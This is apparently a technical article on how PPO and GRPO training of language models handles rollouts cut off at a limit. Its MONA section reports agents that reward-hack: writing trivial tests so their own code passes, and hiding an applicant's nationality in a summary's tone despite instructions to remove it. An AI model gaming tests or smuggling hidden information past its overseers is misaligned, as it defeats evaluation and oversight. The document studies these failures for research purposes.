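When the code leaves unfinished answers out of both, it trains the model to be correct when it finishes, and the long method is better at that. But if the long method never finished within the limit, neither form of masking would give the update any evidence about it. A result beyond the cutoff never enters the update, so filtering doesn't lengthen the effective horizon.

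### Finishing the answers later

If the unfinished answers are worth keeping, the system can pause them and continue them after the next update, as T-PPO does. In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) used such partial rollouts to train a Moonshot AI model with a method that, like GRPO, has no value network.

T-PPO can train immediately on the first part of an answer that will be resumed, but GRPO has no advantage for those tokens until the whole answer has a score. The six finished answers may have to wait too, because the group average depends on all eight. A correct answer among the six gets an advantage of +0.77 if both resumed answers turn out correct and +1.29 if both turn out wrong.

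When the model resumes a paused answer, each token still gets credit for the real result of the complete answer, as if the model had written it in one go. The effective horizon is the length of the complete answer, and the pause only delays the update.

Partial rollouts can still skew the sample if the system starts training as soon as enough answers have finished, because short answers finish first and dominate the early batches. To prevent this, the system described in *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) assigns a set of problems to each update in advance and waits for the longest answer in that set. Meanwhile, idle hardware starts on problems for later updates. The current update uses only answers from its assigned set, so quick answers to other problems can't replace slow ones.

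Mixing model versions within one answer can also make the model worse. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, measured the cost with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| How the model was trained | AIME 2024 score | GPU days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for every answer | 40.3 | 98.1 |
| Ordinary partial rollouts | 23.7 | 51.6 |
| Partial rollouts with RollVerify | 39.8 | 57.5 |

Before resuming an answer, RollVerify compares each token's probability under the latest model with its probability under the version that generated it. If the two differ too much, the system deletes the text from that point on and the latest model regenerates it. Discarding old answers outright worked less well. For a 4-billion-parameter model, discarding answers by age barely improved on ordinary partial rollouts. A strict limit on the change in probabilities restored the score but made training slower than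 waiting for every answer to finish.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, uses a milder correction. The system records which version of the model generated each token and the token's probability at the time, so that the update can adjust for differences between versions.

Resuming unfinished answers postpones the choice of a boundary rule but doesn't always remove it. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a paper on a trillion-parameter model, describes a system that stops all rollouts when they have used up a shared token budget and resumes them after the update. Before each iteration, the system also deletes unfinished rollouts that have waited too many iterations, which amounts to leaving out the longest answers.

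### Grading an unfinished answer

A grader can score an unfinished answer by how likely it is to succeed. It could be a trained network, another language model or a person. The score enters the GRPO advantage in the same place as the real result:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i + g(s_T) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

$R_i$ is the reward the rollout earned before the cutoff, $g(s_T)$ is the grader's score for the unfinished state, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the eight totals. PPO with bootstrapping also adds a prediction at the cutoff, $V(s_T)$, to the observed reward, but it subtracts a different baseline. If $g$ predicts the same thing as $V$, the grader serves as a critic at the cutoff.

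In the group of eight, the unfinished answer with a score of 0.8 gets an advantage of +0.65, and the one with 0.2 gets −0.65. The model therefore learns to reach promising states even if it can't finish from there before the limit. GRPO doesn't predict value partway through an answer, so every token in the promising answer gets the same credit, and the grader's score counts in full even for the first token.

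Li and colleagues, who replaced the reward with a frozen critic's prediction, also tried this combination. In one training run, they kept the critic's length-corrected score as the reward but calculated advantages by comparing answers within a group. This algorithm would usually be called critic-free, but its entire reward came from a network that had learned to predict results.

The grader also has to be accurate in ways that matter less for a critic. As the racing example showed, a critic that overrates every outcome equally does no harm. But if a grader overrates every unfinished answer equally, the error doesn't cancel in a group that mixes real results with grades. Suppose the grader scores each unfinished answer 0.3 too high, so that the two get 1.1 and 0.5. The promising one then has an advantage of +1.10, while the correct answers get +0.89. Training would favour an answer that looks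 promising at the limit over one that is finished and correct.

This kind of error is realistic. Li and colleagues compared nine versions of their critic from different points in training. All nine ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well, but the threshold that best separated the two ranged from 0.46 to 1.08, even though the critic was supposed to predict a probability. Their method avoids mixing the scales because the same critic scores every answer 0 or 1. If the critic also judged the finished answers correctly, the group of eight would have four ones and four zeros, and the promising unfinished answer would get the full +1.

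The conversion also helps with another weakness of GRPO. If all eight answers are unfinished and a grader gives half of them 0.50 and half 0.52, dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1. With real results of 0 or 1, a group of equally good answers often ties and has no effect on the update, but continuous grades rarely tie. A small bias in the grader, for example towards shorter answers, can then determine the whole update. Li and colleagues report that a policy trained on the continuous score at first did better than PPO with real results but later lost its gain.

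How far ahead the model learns to look depends on what the grader predicts. If it predicts whether the finished answer will be correct, the horizon extends to the end of the answer. A grader could also predict further ahead. Suppose a coding agent stops after 50 steps, which take at most an hour, and a language model grades its unfinished program by predicting how easy other programmers will find it to maintain next year. GRPO would then train the agent for consequences a year away.

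A grader might also assume that an expert will finish the work, whereas a critic predicts what the current policy would earn. The agent would then get credit for reaching a state it couldn't make use of itself. If nobody continues the rollouts, no later result will correct the grader.

Training without a critic can therefore still reward an agent for predicted consequences past the cutoff. Ruling this out requires checking both whether the algorithm has a value network and how the reward treats unfinished work.

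### MONA: an overseer's forecast in place of later rewards

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) deliberately uses such a forecast. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a high reward later.

MONA gives an action credit only for the reward at its own step, as if $\gamma$ were 0. To make the agent plan ahead anyway, an overseer adds approval for actions that look useful for the future:

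$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

The first term is the immediate reward and the second is the overseer's approval. This resembles the one-step target $r + \gamma V(s')$, with a boundary after every action and the approval in place of the critic's prediction. The important difference is that a critic learns its forecast from the rewards that followed similar states, while MONA's overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences.

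In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the test-writing step got credit when the code later passed, so the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the test-writing step was trained only on a score for the tests themselves. The measured reward was lower, but the code was much better. Both versions received the same scores at each step, and Farquhar and colleagues ran each with ten random seeds.

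The same pattern appeared in a loan task and a gridworld. In the loan task, a model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve it. Unlike the MONA agent, the ordinary agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary, which improved its later decision.

The approval works as intended only if it doesn't depend on what happens next. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval for a loan summary by letting a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result. Although that model didn't change during training, the agent still learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. Running a frozen policy to the end and using its reward is one way to estimate the value of a state, so the approval reflected later consequences much as a critic's prediction would.

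The same could happen with a grader for unfinished answers. If its developers train it on how earlier rollouts turned out, as Li and colleagues did with their critic, it can learn to favour any early action that led to a high score, including a hack that no person would recognize. If the grader instead relies on an overseer's judgement, the agent gets credit only for plans that the overseer considers good.

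MONA doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, and the agent still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues also expect MONA to miss good strategies that people don't understand, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

### Learning from the first tenth of an answer

A training method can also get a useful signal from an unfinished answer by scoring each token as the model writes it. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model compares its own choices with the student's. For each token $y_t$, the signal is

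$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)},$$

where both probabilities depend on the text so far. The signal is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. In the version that uses only the signal at the same position, no token has to wait for the end of the answer.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, tested how much of an answer this method needs. They trained two pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A full answer could have up to 15,360 tokens, and the shortened versions stopped after a fixed share of that length. All models could write full answers when tested, and the scores are averages over three mathematics contests.

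| Part of the answer used in training | First pair, score (%) | First pair, hours | Second pair, score (%) | Second pair, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full length | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
| First 50% | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| First 25% | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |

Training on at most 1,536 tokens therefore worked about as well as training on full answers, and slightly better for the second pair. When Zhang and colleagues trained on one segment of an answer at a time, the early and middle segments helped most, while some of the late ones made the model worse than it was before training. They attribute this to the student gradually drifting into text that is unfamiliar to the teacher, which makes the teacher's feedback less reliable.

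They also checked whether a good opening alone would explain the results. An untrained student improved much less by continuing from teacher-written openings than it did by training on openings of the same relative length. They conclude that the student learns reasoning patterns it can use throughout an answer.

The student's training includes no reward or prediction for the part after the cutoff, but it may still reflect later consequences, because the teachers were trained with reinforcement learning. If their training made them more likely to choose openings that led to correct results, the student learns some of that preference by copying them. The teacher's probabilities then act a little like a grade based on how such answers tend to end.

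Copying only the beginning of a run failed when later steps required different behaviour. In a simulated control task of up to 50 steps, the student had to steer around an obstacle to reach a target. It succeeded in 100% of attempts after training on full runs, 93% after training on the first quarter of each run, and 0% after training on the first fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student trained on the first fifth may have learned the initial direction but not how to get past the obstacle.

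Zhang and colleagues ask whether short rollouts could also work for reinforcement learning on verified answers, where a program checks the final result. They see evaluating the rollouts as a central difficulty. A teacher can score every token of an unfinished answer, but a checker can only score a result, and the first tenth of an answer usually doesn't contain one. GRPO with such a checker would often have eight unfinished answers with identical scores and learn nothing from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore think short rollouts would need a reliable substitute for the final check, such as a proxy evaluation of the unfinished work.

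## PPO and GRPO compared when reaching the limit counts as failure

GRPO can train a model for consequences past the cutoff if a grader predicts them, and PPO can ignore those consequences even with a critic. Wei and colleagues, for example, set the value after the last step to zero and give their agents a reward of 0 for running out of turns or tokens. PPO and GRPO then have the same objective, which includes nothing past the limit, so any difference in their results comes from what the critic contributes within the rollout.

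### What an agent can earn at the limit

In the longest tasks of the comparison, a language model agent works at a command line. It has up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens of context, and no single turn may exceed 32,768 tokens. When the agent submits its work, a hidden test script scores the result between 0 and 1. If it reaches any limit before submitting, it scores 0, however good its work is.

Suppose an agent has one turn left and a program that would score 0.4. It can submit the program, or it can start a repair that would raise the score to 0.9 but needs two more turns. Because reaching the limit counts as failure, starting the repair is worth 0, so PPO and GRPO both train the agent to submit. If the limit were a truncation and the algorithm had a correct critic, starting the repair would be worth 0.9.

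Adding the critic's estimate after the last step would not change this by itself. Wei and colleagues train the critic with $\lambda = 1$, so its target at every token is the final reward of the rollout. An agent still working at the limit gets 0, so the critic learns to predict roughly 0 for an agent about to reach the limit. To predict 0.9, it would have to train on rollouts that continued past the limit. The one-step rollouts in the Last Moment problem were missing the same kind of data, since no agent stayed long enough to receive a penalty.

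The other tasks are shorter. In the mathematics task, a model writes up to 4,096 tokens and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the two control tasks, an agent swings up a pole (Pendulum) or makes a robot run (HalfCheetah). Each episode lasts exactly 5, 25 or 200 steps, and the agent receives its whole reward, rescaled between 0 and 1, at the last step. The agent's input includes the fraction of the time that has passed, as Pardo and colleagues recommend when the time limit is part of the task.

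In the three-step gridworld, value leaked to states that were out of reach even though the algorithm used a value of zero at the cutoff. Little value can leak that way here, because the critic trains on complete returns and its input indicates how much time is left, through the clock in the control tasks and at least roughly through the length of the text in the language tasks.

### Credit and noise inside the rollout

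A made-up terminal task shows what the critic does change. The agent starts with a 30% chance of success. At turn 12 it finds the cause of a bug, which raises the chance to 80%, and the critic predicts both numbers correctly. The table gives the advantages before scaling, assuming nothing else important happens until the last turn.

| Method | Turn 12, task solved | Turn 12, task failed | Last turn, task solved | Last turn, task failed |
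|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Critic as a baseline only, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Critic's next prediction, $\lambda = 0$ | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

Once the agent has found the bug, it solves the task four times out of five. With an accurate critic, all three methods give the discovery at turn 12 the same average advantage, +0.5 in every row. At $\lambda = 0$, a single rollout is enough to get this value, but GRPO and the $\lambda = 1$ version give the discovery a negative advantage whenever a later mistake makes the agent fail.

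GRPO also gives the last turn an average of +0.5, whatever the agent does there. This constant has no effect on average, because it applies equally to every action the agent might have taken, but it adds noise in a small batch. The critic removes the constant by subtracting 0.8 instead of 0.3.

The drawback of $\lambda = 0$ is bias. If the critic still predicts 0.3 after the discovery, turn 12 gets no credit, and collecting more rollouts doesn't help unless the critic improves. The other two rows still average +0.5. None of the rows includes anything that happens after the task ends or the limit cuts it off.

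### Setting λ by the length of the rollout

PPO can move between these extremes by changing $\lambda$. The rule that Qi and colleagues use to keep the final outcome from fading in long answers comes from the *VAPO* paper, and most of the recent critic-based methods use it. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the rule sets

$$\lambda(H) = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}.$$

The span of observed errors in GAE is about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which here equals $\alpha H$. So $\alpha$ sets the span as a share of the rollout. At the first step, which is furthest from the end, the observed outcome has a weight of about

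$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}\right)^{H} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}.$$

This is the smallest weight in the rollout, and it hardly depends on the rollout's length. The weight halfway through is $e^{-1/(2\alpha)}$ by the same reasoning.

| $\alpha$ | Span as a share of the rollout | Weight on the outcome at the first step | Weight on the outcome halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.000045 | 0.007 |
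| 0.5 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 150% | 0.51 | 0.72 |

Wei and colleagues compare these three settings. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the early part of a rollout depends almost entirely on the critic, while at $\alpha = 1.5$ the observed outcome gets at least half the weight throughout. The formula gives a negative $\lambda$ when $\alpha H$ is less than 1. For example, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 5 steps would give $\lambda = -1$, so the code uses 0 instead.

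A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the end of the rollout but adds nothing from beyond it. Because the value after the last step is zero, the distant result an early action gets credit for is the score at submission or at the limit.

### Alignment, noise scale and the crossover batch size

Wei and colleagues explain when a critic is worth having by looking at the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights would raise the average reward fastest. No algorithm computes this gradient exactly. Each rollout gives a noisy estimate of it, and the update uses the average of the estimates in a batch.

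Two numbers describe how good that average is. The alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and the direction an algorithm would get from infinitely many rollouts. It is 1 if they agree exactly and 0 if they are at right angles. The noise scale, $\nu$, measures how widely the single-rollout estimates scatter, relative to the squared length of their average. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

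$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

A batch as large as the noise scale gets about 71% of the way to $c$. Larger batches get closer to $c$ but can't exceed it.

Bootstrapping inside the rollout usually lowers both numbers. PPO's estimates scatter less, but errors in the critic tilt their average. If PPO leads at small batches, the formula predicts that GRPO catches up at

$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - q}, \qquad q = \left(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\right)^2.$$

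Invented values for $c$ and $\nu$ make the trade-off easier to see:

| Method | $c$ | $\nu$ | Cosine at 128 rollouts | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 4,000 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| PPO, heavy bootstrapping | 0.8 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| PPO, light bootstrapping | 0.98 | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

GRPO overtakes the heavily bootstrapped version at about 4,300 rollouts and the lightly bootstrapped one at about 21,000. After the second crossover, the difference is so small that a training experiment might not detect it.

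The control tasks use Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An alignment of 1 is realistic for this version. Including a rollout's own reward in the group average multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/G$, which shortens it but doesn't change its direction.

The true gradient here is that of the objective that stops at the limit. If the task continues past the limit, an algorithm can be perfectly aligned with that objective and still learn the wrong thing. In the Last Moment problem, an agent that jumps half the time gets opposite updates for its last step under the two boundary rules, so the cosine between them is −1 for that decision. Collecting more rollouts with zero at the cutoff would only make the agent learn to jump more reliably, because larger batches don't remove the bias from a wrong boundary rule.

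Rollout length affects the noise too. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the basic estimator without a baseline satisfies

$$\nu \le \frac{CH}{\lVert g \rVert^2} - 1,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $C$ limits the average squared size of one action's contribution. Each extra action adds its own randomness, while the rollout still supplies only one score. The bound doesn't say that the noise must grow, but Wei and colleagues measured growth in both control tasks. Between 5 and 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah.

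They estimated the true gradient from about two million rollouts at each checkpoint. The cosine formula predicted the results at smaller batch sizes with a typical error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons. So the trade-off occurs there, although a critic doesn't always reduce the noise.

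### What more than 1,200 training runs found

The comparison includes 96 runs with language models and more than 1,100 with small networks. Wei and colleagues gave PPO and GRPO the same starting policy, policy objective and number of rollouts per update. They varied the batch size in steps of four.

| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B Base | Qwen3.5-4B |
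| Longest rollout | 5, 25 or 200 steps | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens |
| Rollouts per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates to the policy | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

On the terminal tasks, the critic helped at the two smaller batch sizes and made no clear difference at the largest. The scores are averages over two benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 18.0%.

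| Rollouts per update | GRPO (%) | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ (%) | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

With 128 rollouts per update, GRPO trains on only 8 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, while PPO trains on 128 tasks with one attempt at each. A different group size might have helped GRPO on the terminal tasks, where Wei and colleagues did not test other sizes. In mathematics and HalfCheetah, they found that groups of 16 were close to the best choice at every batch size they tested.

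The results in mathematics were similar, but the differences were smaller. With 4 rollouts per update, the best PPO version averaged 43.0% on five tests and GRPO averaged 40.3%. With 1,024 rollouts, GRPO averaged 48.3%, level with the lightly bootstrapped PPO versions and two points higher than PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$.

In the control tasks, GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO when the rollouts were longer. In Pendulum, GRPO was ahead of PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ when each update used at least 4 rollouts of 5 steps, 256 of 25 steps, or 65,536 of 200 steps. In HalfCheetah with 200-step rollouts, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ or 1.5 was still ahead at 65,536 rollouts per update.

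Wei and colleagues describe this as an effect of the horizon, meaning the length of the rollout. GRPO and PPO both counted the same final reward in full, so the result doesn't show that a critic makes an agent look further ahead. The longer rollouts made it harder to work out which actions had earned the reward.

A variant of PPO with $\lambda = 1$ supports this reading. It uses the critic only as a baseline and never bootstraps, but its score on the control tasks was within 0.004 of that of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the critic helped in that setting mostly by providing a better baseline.

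The critic also requires computing time. PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update reached about the same terminal score as GRPO with 512, in an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO runs. A developer who trained only one model would have to add those hours, for a total of about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing.

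The terminal results are the least certain, because each number comes from a single training run. The 4.7-point lead at batch 128 is large compared with the variation between repeated tests of the same model, but those tests don't measure variation between training runs. Each language-model setting also used only one starting model, and the terminal and mathematics tasks differ in much more than length. Every run had a fixed number of updates, so a run with 2,048 rollouts per update used 16 times as many rollouts as one with 128. The measurements of alignment and noise cover only the control tasks.

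The comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of the limit itself. The terminal agents averaged 26 to 30 turns, so many of them probably finished well before turn 64, and no run used a different boundary rule.

### GRPO on the standard control tasks

An earlier comparison favoured the critic more strongly, but it let PPO bootstrap past the end of a rollout. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO outside language models, on five standard control tasks with ten seeds each. PPO did much better on all of them except CartPole, a short pole-balancing task.

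| | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 128 steps | Complete episodes |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 1 |
| When a rollout stops mid-episode | The critic's estimate | Doesn't occur |
| Credit | Different at each step | The same for the whole episode |

The paper doesn't specify what PPO does at the environments' own time limits. It took its default settings from CleanRL, whose PPO program for continuous actions set the value after a timeout to zero in at least one version, but those settings may not include that rule. With a limit of 1,000 steps, about seven out of eight 128-step rollouts end mid-episode, so how PPO handles the time limit affects only a minority of the cuts.

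de Oliveira and colleagues also compared PPO on 128-step rollouts with a version that waited for complete episodes and didn't bootstrap. They found bootstrapping essential for HalfCheetah, helpful for Acrobot (a two-jointed pendulum) and harmful for CartPole. This looks like evidence for the value after the cutoff, but another difference could explain much of it. With eight environments in parallel and a budget of a million steps, 128-step rollouts allow about 980 rounds of updates. If a HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, complete episodes allow only 125.

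A longer horizon can't explain PPO's lead on HalfCheetah, because GRPO had the longer horizon. PPO's discount gave a reward 100 steps away only 37% of its weight, while GRPO with $\gamma = 1$ counted every reward in the episode in full and still failed to learn.

Lowering the discount factor helped GRPO. On most tasks 0.99 worked best, but on HalfCheetah the best value was around 0.9, although the paper's list of tested values includes 0.95 and not 0.9. The paper attributes the difference to HalfCheetah episodes always running to the limit, however badly the robot moves. On other tasks, a robot that falls has a much shorter episode than one that stays up, so even a single score for the whole episode separates good runs from bad ones. Actions in HalfCheetah also have mostly short-lived effects, so distant rewards add more noise than information.

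A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about ten steps, or half a second for HalfCheetah. This improved learning by making the agent more short-sighted, which is consistent with Schulman and colleagues' use of the discount to reduce noise. It isn't clear from the paper how the discount enters a score shared by the whole episode. If discounting starts from the first step, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight, and later actions get credit for rewards that came before them.

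The two studies also formed groups differently. Wei and colleagues compared rollouts from the same starting state, as GRPO does with answers to the same question. De Oliveira and colleagues compared whichever episodes ran in parallel, so part of the difference in their scores came from the starting states. They suspect this is why smaller groups worked better.

### Critic-based methods of 2026 at the limit

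Other recent methods with a critic also seem to train only for what happens inside the rollout, apart from those that, like T-PPO, bootstrap at a cut. Their settings are similar to those of Wei and colleagues:

| Work | Longest rollout | $\lambda$ for the policy | Value after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 64 turns, 65,536 tokens | Adaptive, $\alpha$ up to 1.5 | Zero |
| Qi and colleagues | 24,000 tokens | Adaptive, $\alpha = 0.4$ | Zero |
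| *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 300 turns, 128,000 tokens | Adaptive, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Not specified |
| Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique* | 32,768 tokens | 1 | Not needed |

Qi and colleagues build the assumption into the critic itself. An ordinary critic can output any number, and in their tests it often predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, although the reward was always 0 or 1. At $\lambda = 0.99$, these impossible values made training unstable. Their fix passes the network's raw output $z$ through a function that can't leave the range:

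$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}\right).$$

This is sensible if only the answer counts. If the model went on to further tasks and training was supposed to count them too, the correct value could be 3 or 10, which this critic could never predict. The cube-pushing agent could reach one target after another, so its critic would have needed a much wider range.

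Qi and colleagues define the reward for a completed response but don't specify the score for one that reaches the limit. If the reward code checks for a correct final result, a response cut off before giving one presumably gets 0.

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes SAO, a method its developers used to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model. SAO trains on each rollout as soon as it finishes, without waiting for a group. Its critic learns to predict the rollout's total reward and is updated twice for every policy update so that it can keep up with the changing policy. The paper doesn't specify the reward at the limit or the value after the last token, so how SAO treats rollouts that reach the limit is unknown.

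SAO does change how credit crosses from one turn to the next. When an agent runs a command, the output becomes part of the text, but the agent didn't write it. The one-step error for the last token of turn $i$ therefore skips the output and uses the value at the first token of the next turn:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{start of turn } i+1) - V(\text{end of turn } i).$$

If a test run shows that a repair worked, the critic's prediction rises during the skipped output, and the token that completed the command gets the credit. Replacing the critic with the average of each problem's last eight rewards lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 79.8%. This is further evidence for using the critic as a baseline, although the model could use Python in this version of the task.

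Venkatraman and colleagues, at the French company Mistral AI, don't bootstrap. Their advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, $R - V(s_t)$, so the limit can affect the policy's update only through the rollout's score and the critic's prediction of it. They improve the critic by giving it information that the policy doesn't receive, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku that the model fills in one cell at a time. This helped in all four of their experiments, most of all in Sudoku.

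The critic can receive information that the model's next action can't change, such as a reference solution or the results of other attempts, but not later events in the same rollout. If it received the rollout's own final reward, it could predict $R$ perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. The permitted information makes the prediction of $R$ more accurate, but if $R$ excludes rewards after the limit, the prediction excludes them too.

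Wei and colleagues also gave their critics such information, including the hidden tests for terminal tasks. In mathematics, the informed critic explained 97% of the variation in reward at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. The trained models differed by at most 0.9 points on held-out problems, so much better prediction at the end of the answer hardly changed the policy's performance.

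A critic's finer credit probably matters more in long tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026) starts training with group comparisons and switches to single rollouts once the critic is accurate enough. It reports that the critic assigns useful credit along long sequences of tool use. On problems with a single answer, the critic gained little over a baseline that is the same for the whole answer. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides finer credit without a critic. A step receives more credit if the model gives it a higher probability when shown how the successful attempt ended.

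### What the training libraries supply

Most developers take the advantage calculation from a library. Qi and colleagues started from the 16 June 2026 version of verl, an open-source library for training language models. They describe its default recipe as PPO with $\lambda = 1$ for both the policy and the critic's targets, a critic with unbounded output, and advantages rescaled within each batch.

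With the value after the last token set to zero, as in Venkatraman and colleagues' equations, these defaults reduce to the same $R - V(s_t)$, apart from the rescaling. The library then calculates the same advantages whether an answer ended naturally or ran into the limit, provided both get the same score. To treat the two differently while keeping this calculation, a developer has to change the reward code, as with the punitive score mentioned in *DAPO*, or leave out the unfinished answers. To use the critic's estimate after the last token, a developer has to change the advantage calculation and train the critic on what happens after the limit.

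## Environments that carry over from one rollout to the next

Most of the training described so far starts each rollout from a fresh copy of the environment, so the future that a critic predicts past a task's limit never happens. Some agents instead continue in the environment their previous rollout left. A coding agent, for example, may still have the repository, notes or tools from that rollout, and the continuation that the critic predicted at the cutoff then takes place.

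### A coding agent that inherits its own repository

Suppose an agent gets two programming tasks in a row, one per rollout. In the first rollout, it can rush, which earns an average reward of 0.6, or spend some time tidying the code, which earns 0.5. If the repository carries over, the agent earns 0.8 in the second rollout when the code is tidy and 0.3 when it is messy. Tidying then lowers the first rollout's reward by 0.1 and raises the second's by 0.5. After the second rollout, the developers restore the original repository. For simplicity, there is no discount, and the agent tidies half the time.

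The table gives the average advantage of tidying in the first rollout, before any division by the standard deviation. Rushing has the opposite advantage in every case.

| Rule for the first rollout | Repository reset after each rollout | Repository kept for the second rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Zero after the last step | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Critic's estimate after the last step | −0.05, unless the critic extrapolates | +0.20 |
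| GRPO | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| GRPO, with the second rollout's reward added to the first score | −0.05 | +0.20 |

If the value after the last step is set to zero, tidying is worth 0.5 and rushing 0.6, so the update discourages tidying even if the repository carries over to the next rollout. If a correct critic estimates that value instead, tidying is worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and rushing 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the update encourages tidying.

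GRPO also compares 0.5 with 0.6. The later gain of 0.5 appears in the second rollout's score, so GRPO credits it to that rollout's actions, such as a repair that the tidy code made easy. Tidying gets credit only if the developers add the later reward to the first rollout's score.

If the developers reset the repository between rollouts, a critic trained on long rollouts, where tidy code midway through led to higher reward later, may still predict that reward at the cutoff. The agent then learns to tidy code for a benefit it never gets, much as the agent in the Last Moment problem avoided penalties it would never have received.

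Even when the algorithm uses zero as the value at the cutoff, a step can get some credit for its effect on later rollouts. A critic that can't tell the end of one rollout from the start of the next will value tidy code highly, because rollouts that start with tidy code do well. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the step that tidies the code gets some credit for this rise in value, much as value leaked to distant cells in the three-step gridworld.

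### When the later gain reaches the earlier action

The +0.20 for bootstrapping depends on four conditions: the repository persists, later rollouts start from it, the critic trains on the rewards of those rollouts, and the critic's input shows what carried over.

Saving the repository is not enough by itself. If the system archives it and gives the next rollout a fresh copy of the original, no reward depends on the tidying. If the agent inherits the saved repository but the developers train the critic only on first rollouts, the critic never learns that tidy code raises later rewards.

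The condition about the critic's input is easy to miss with language models, because their critics usually read only the text in the context window. That text includes the agent's edits at the end of the first rollout, but it may contain only the new task at the start of the second. A critic that sees only the task gives both repositories their average value, 0.55. If the code uses this value at the cutoff, tidying is worth 1.05 and rushing 1.15, so the advantage of tidying is −0.05 again. The critic's prediction improves once the agent opens the files, but by then the first rollout has ended. Notes that the system loads into the prompt would avoid this problem.

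Even an inexact critic can make tidying worthwhile, because the predicted difference between the two repositories only has to exceed 0.1, a fifth of the real difference. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ per step, the gain would also have to arrive within about 160 steps to exceed the reward lost by tidying.

### Group averages over different starting points

GRPO has a further problem in the second rollout, because each score partly reflects an earlier rollout. Suppose eight agents continue from their own repositories, four tidy and four messy, and the group's average score is 0.55. An agent that works well in messy code and scores 0.45 gets an advantage of −0.10, while one that works badly in tidy code and scores 0.65 gets +0.10.

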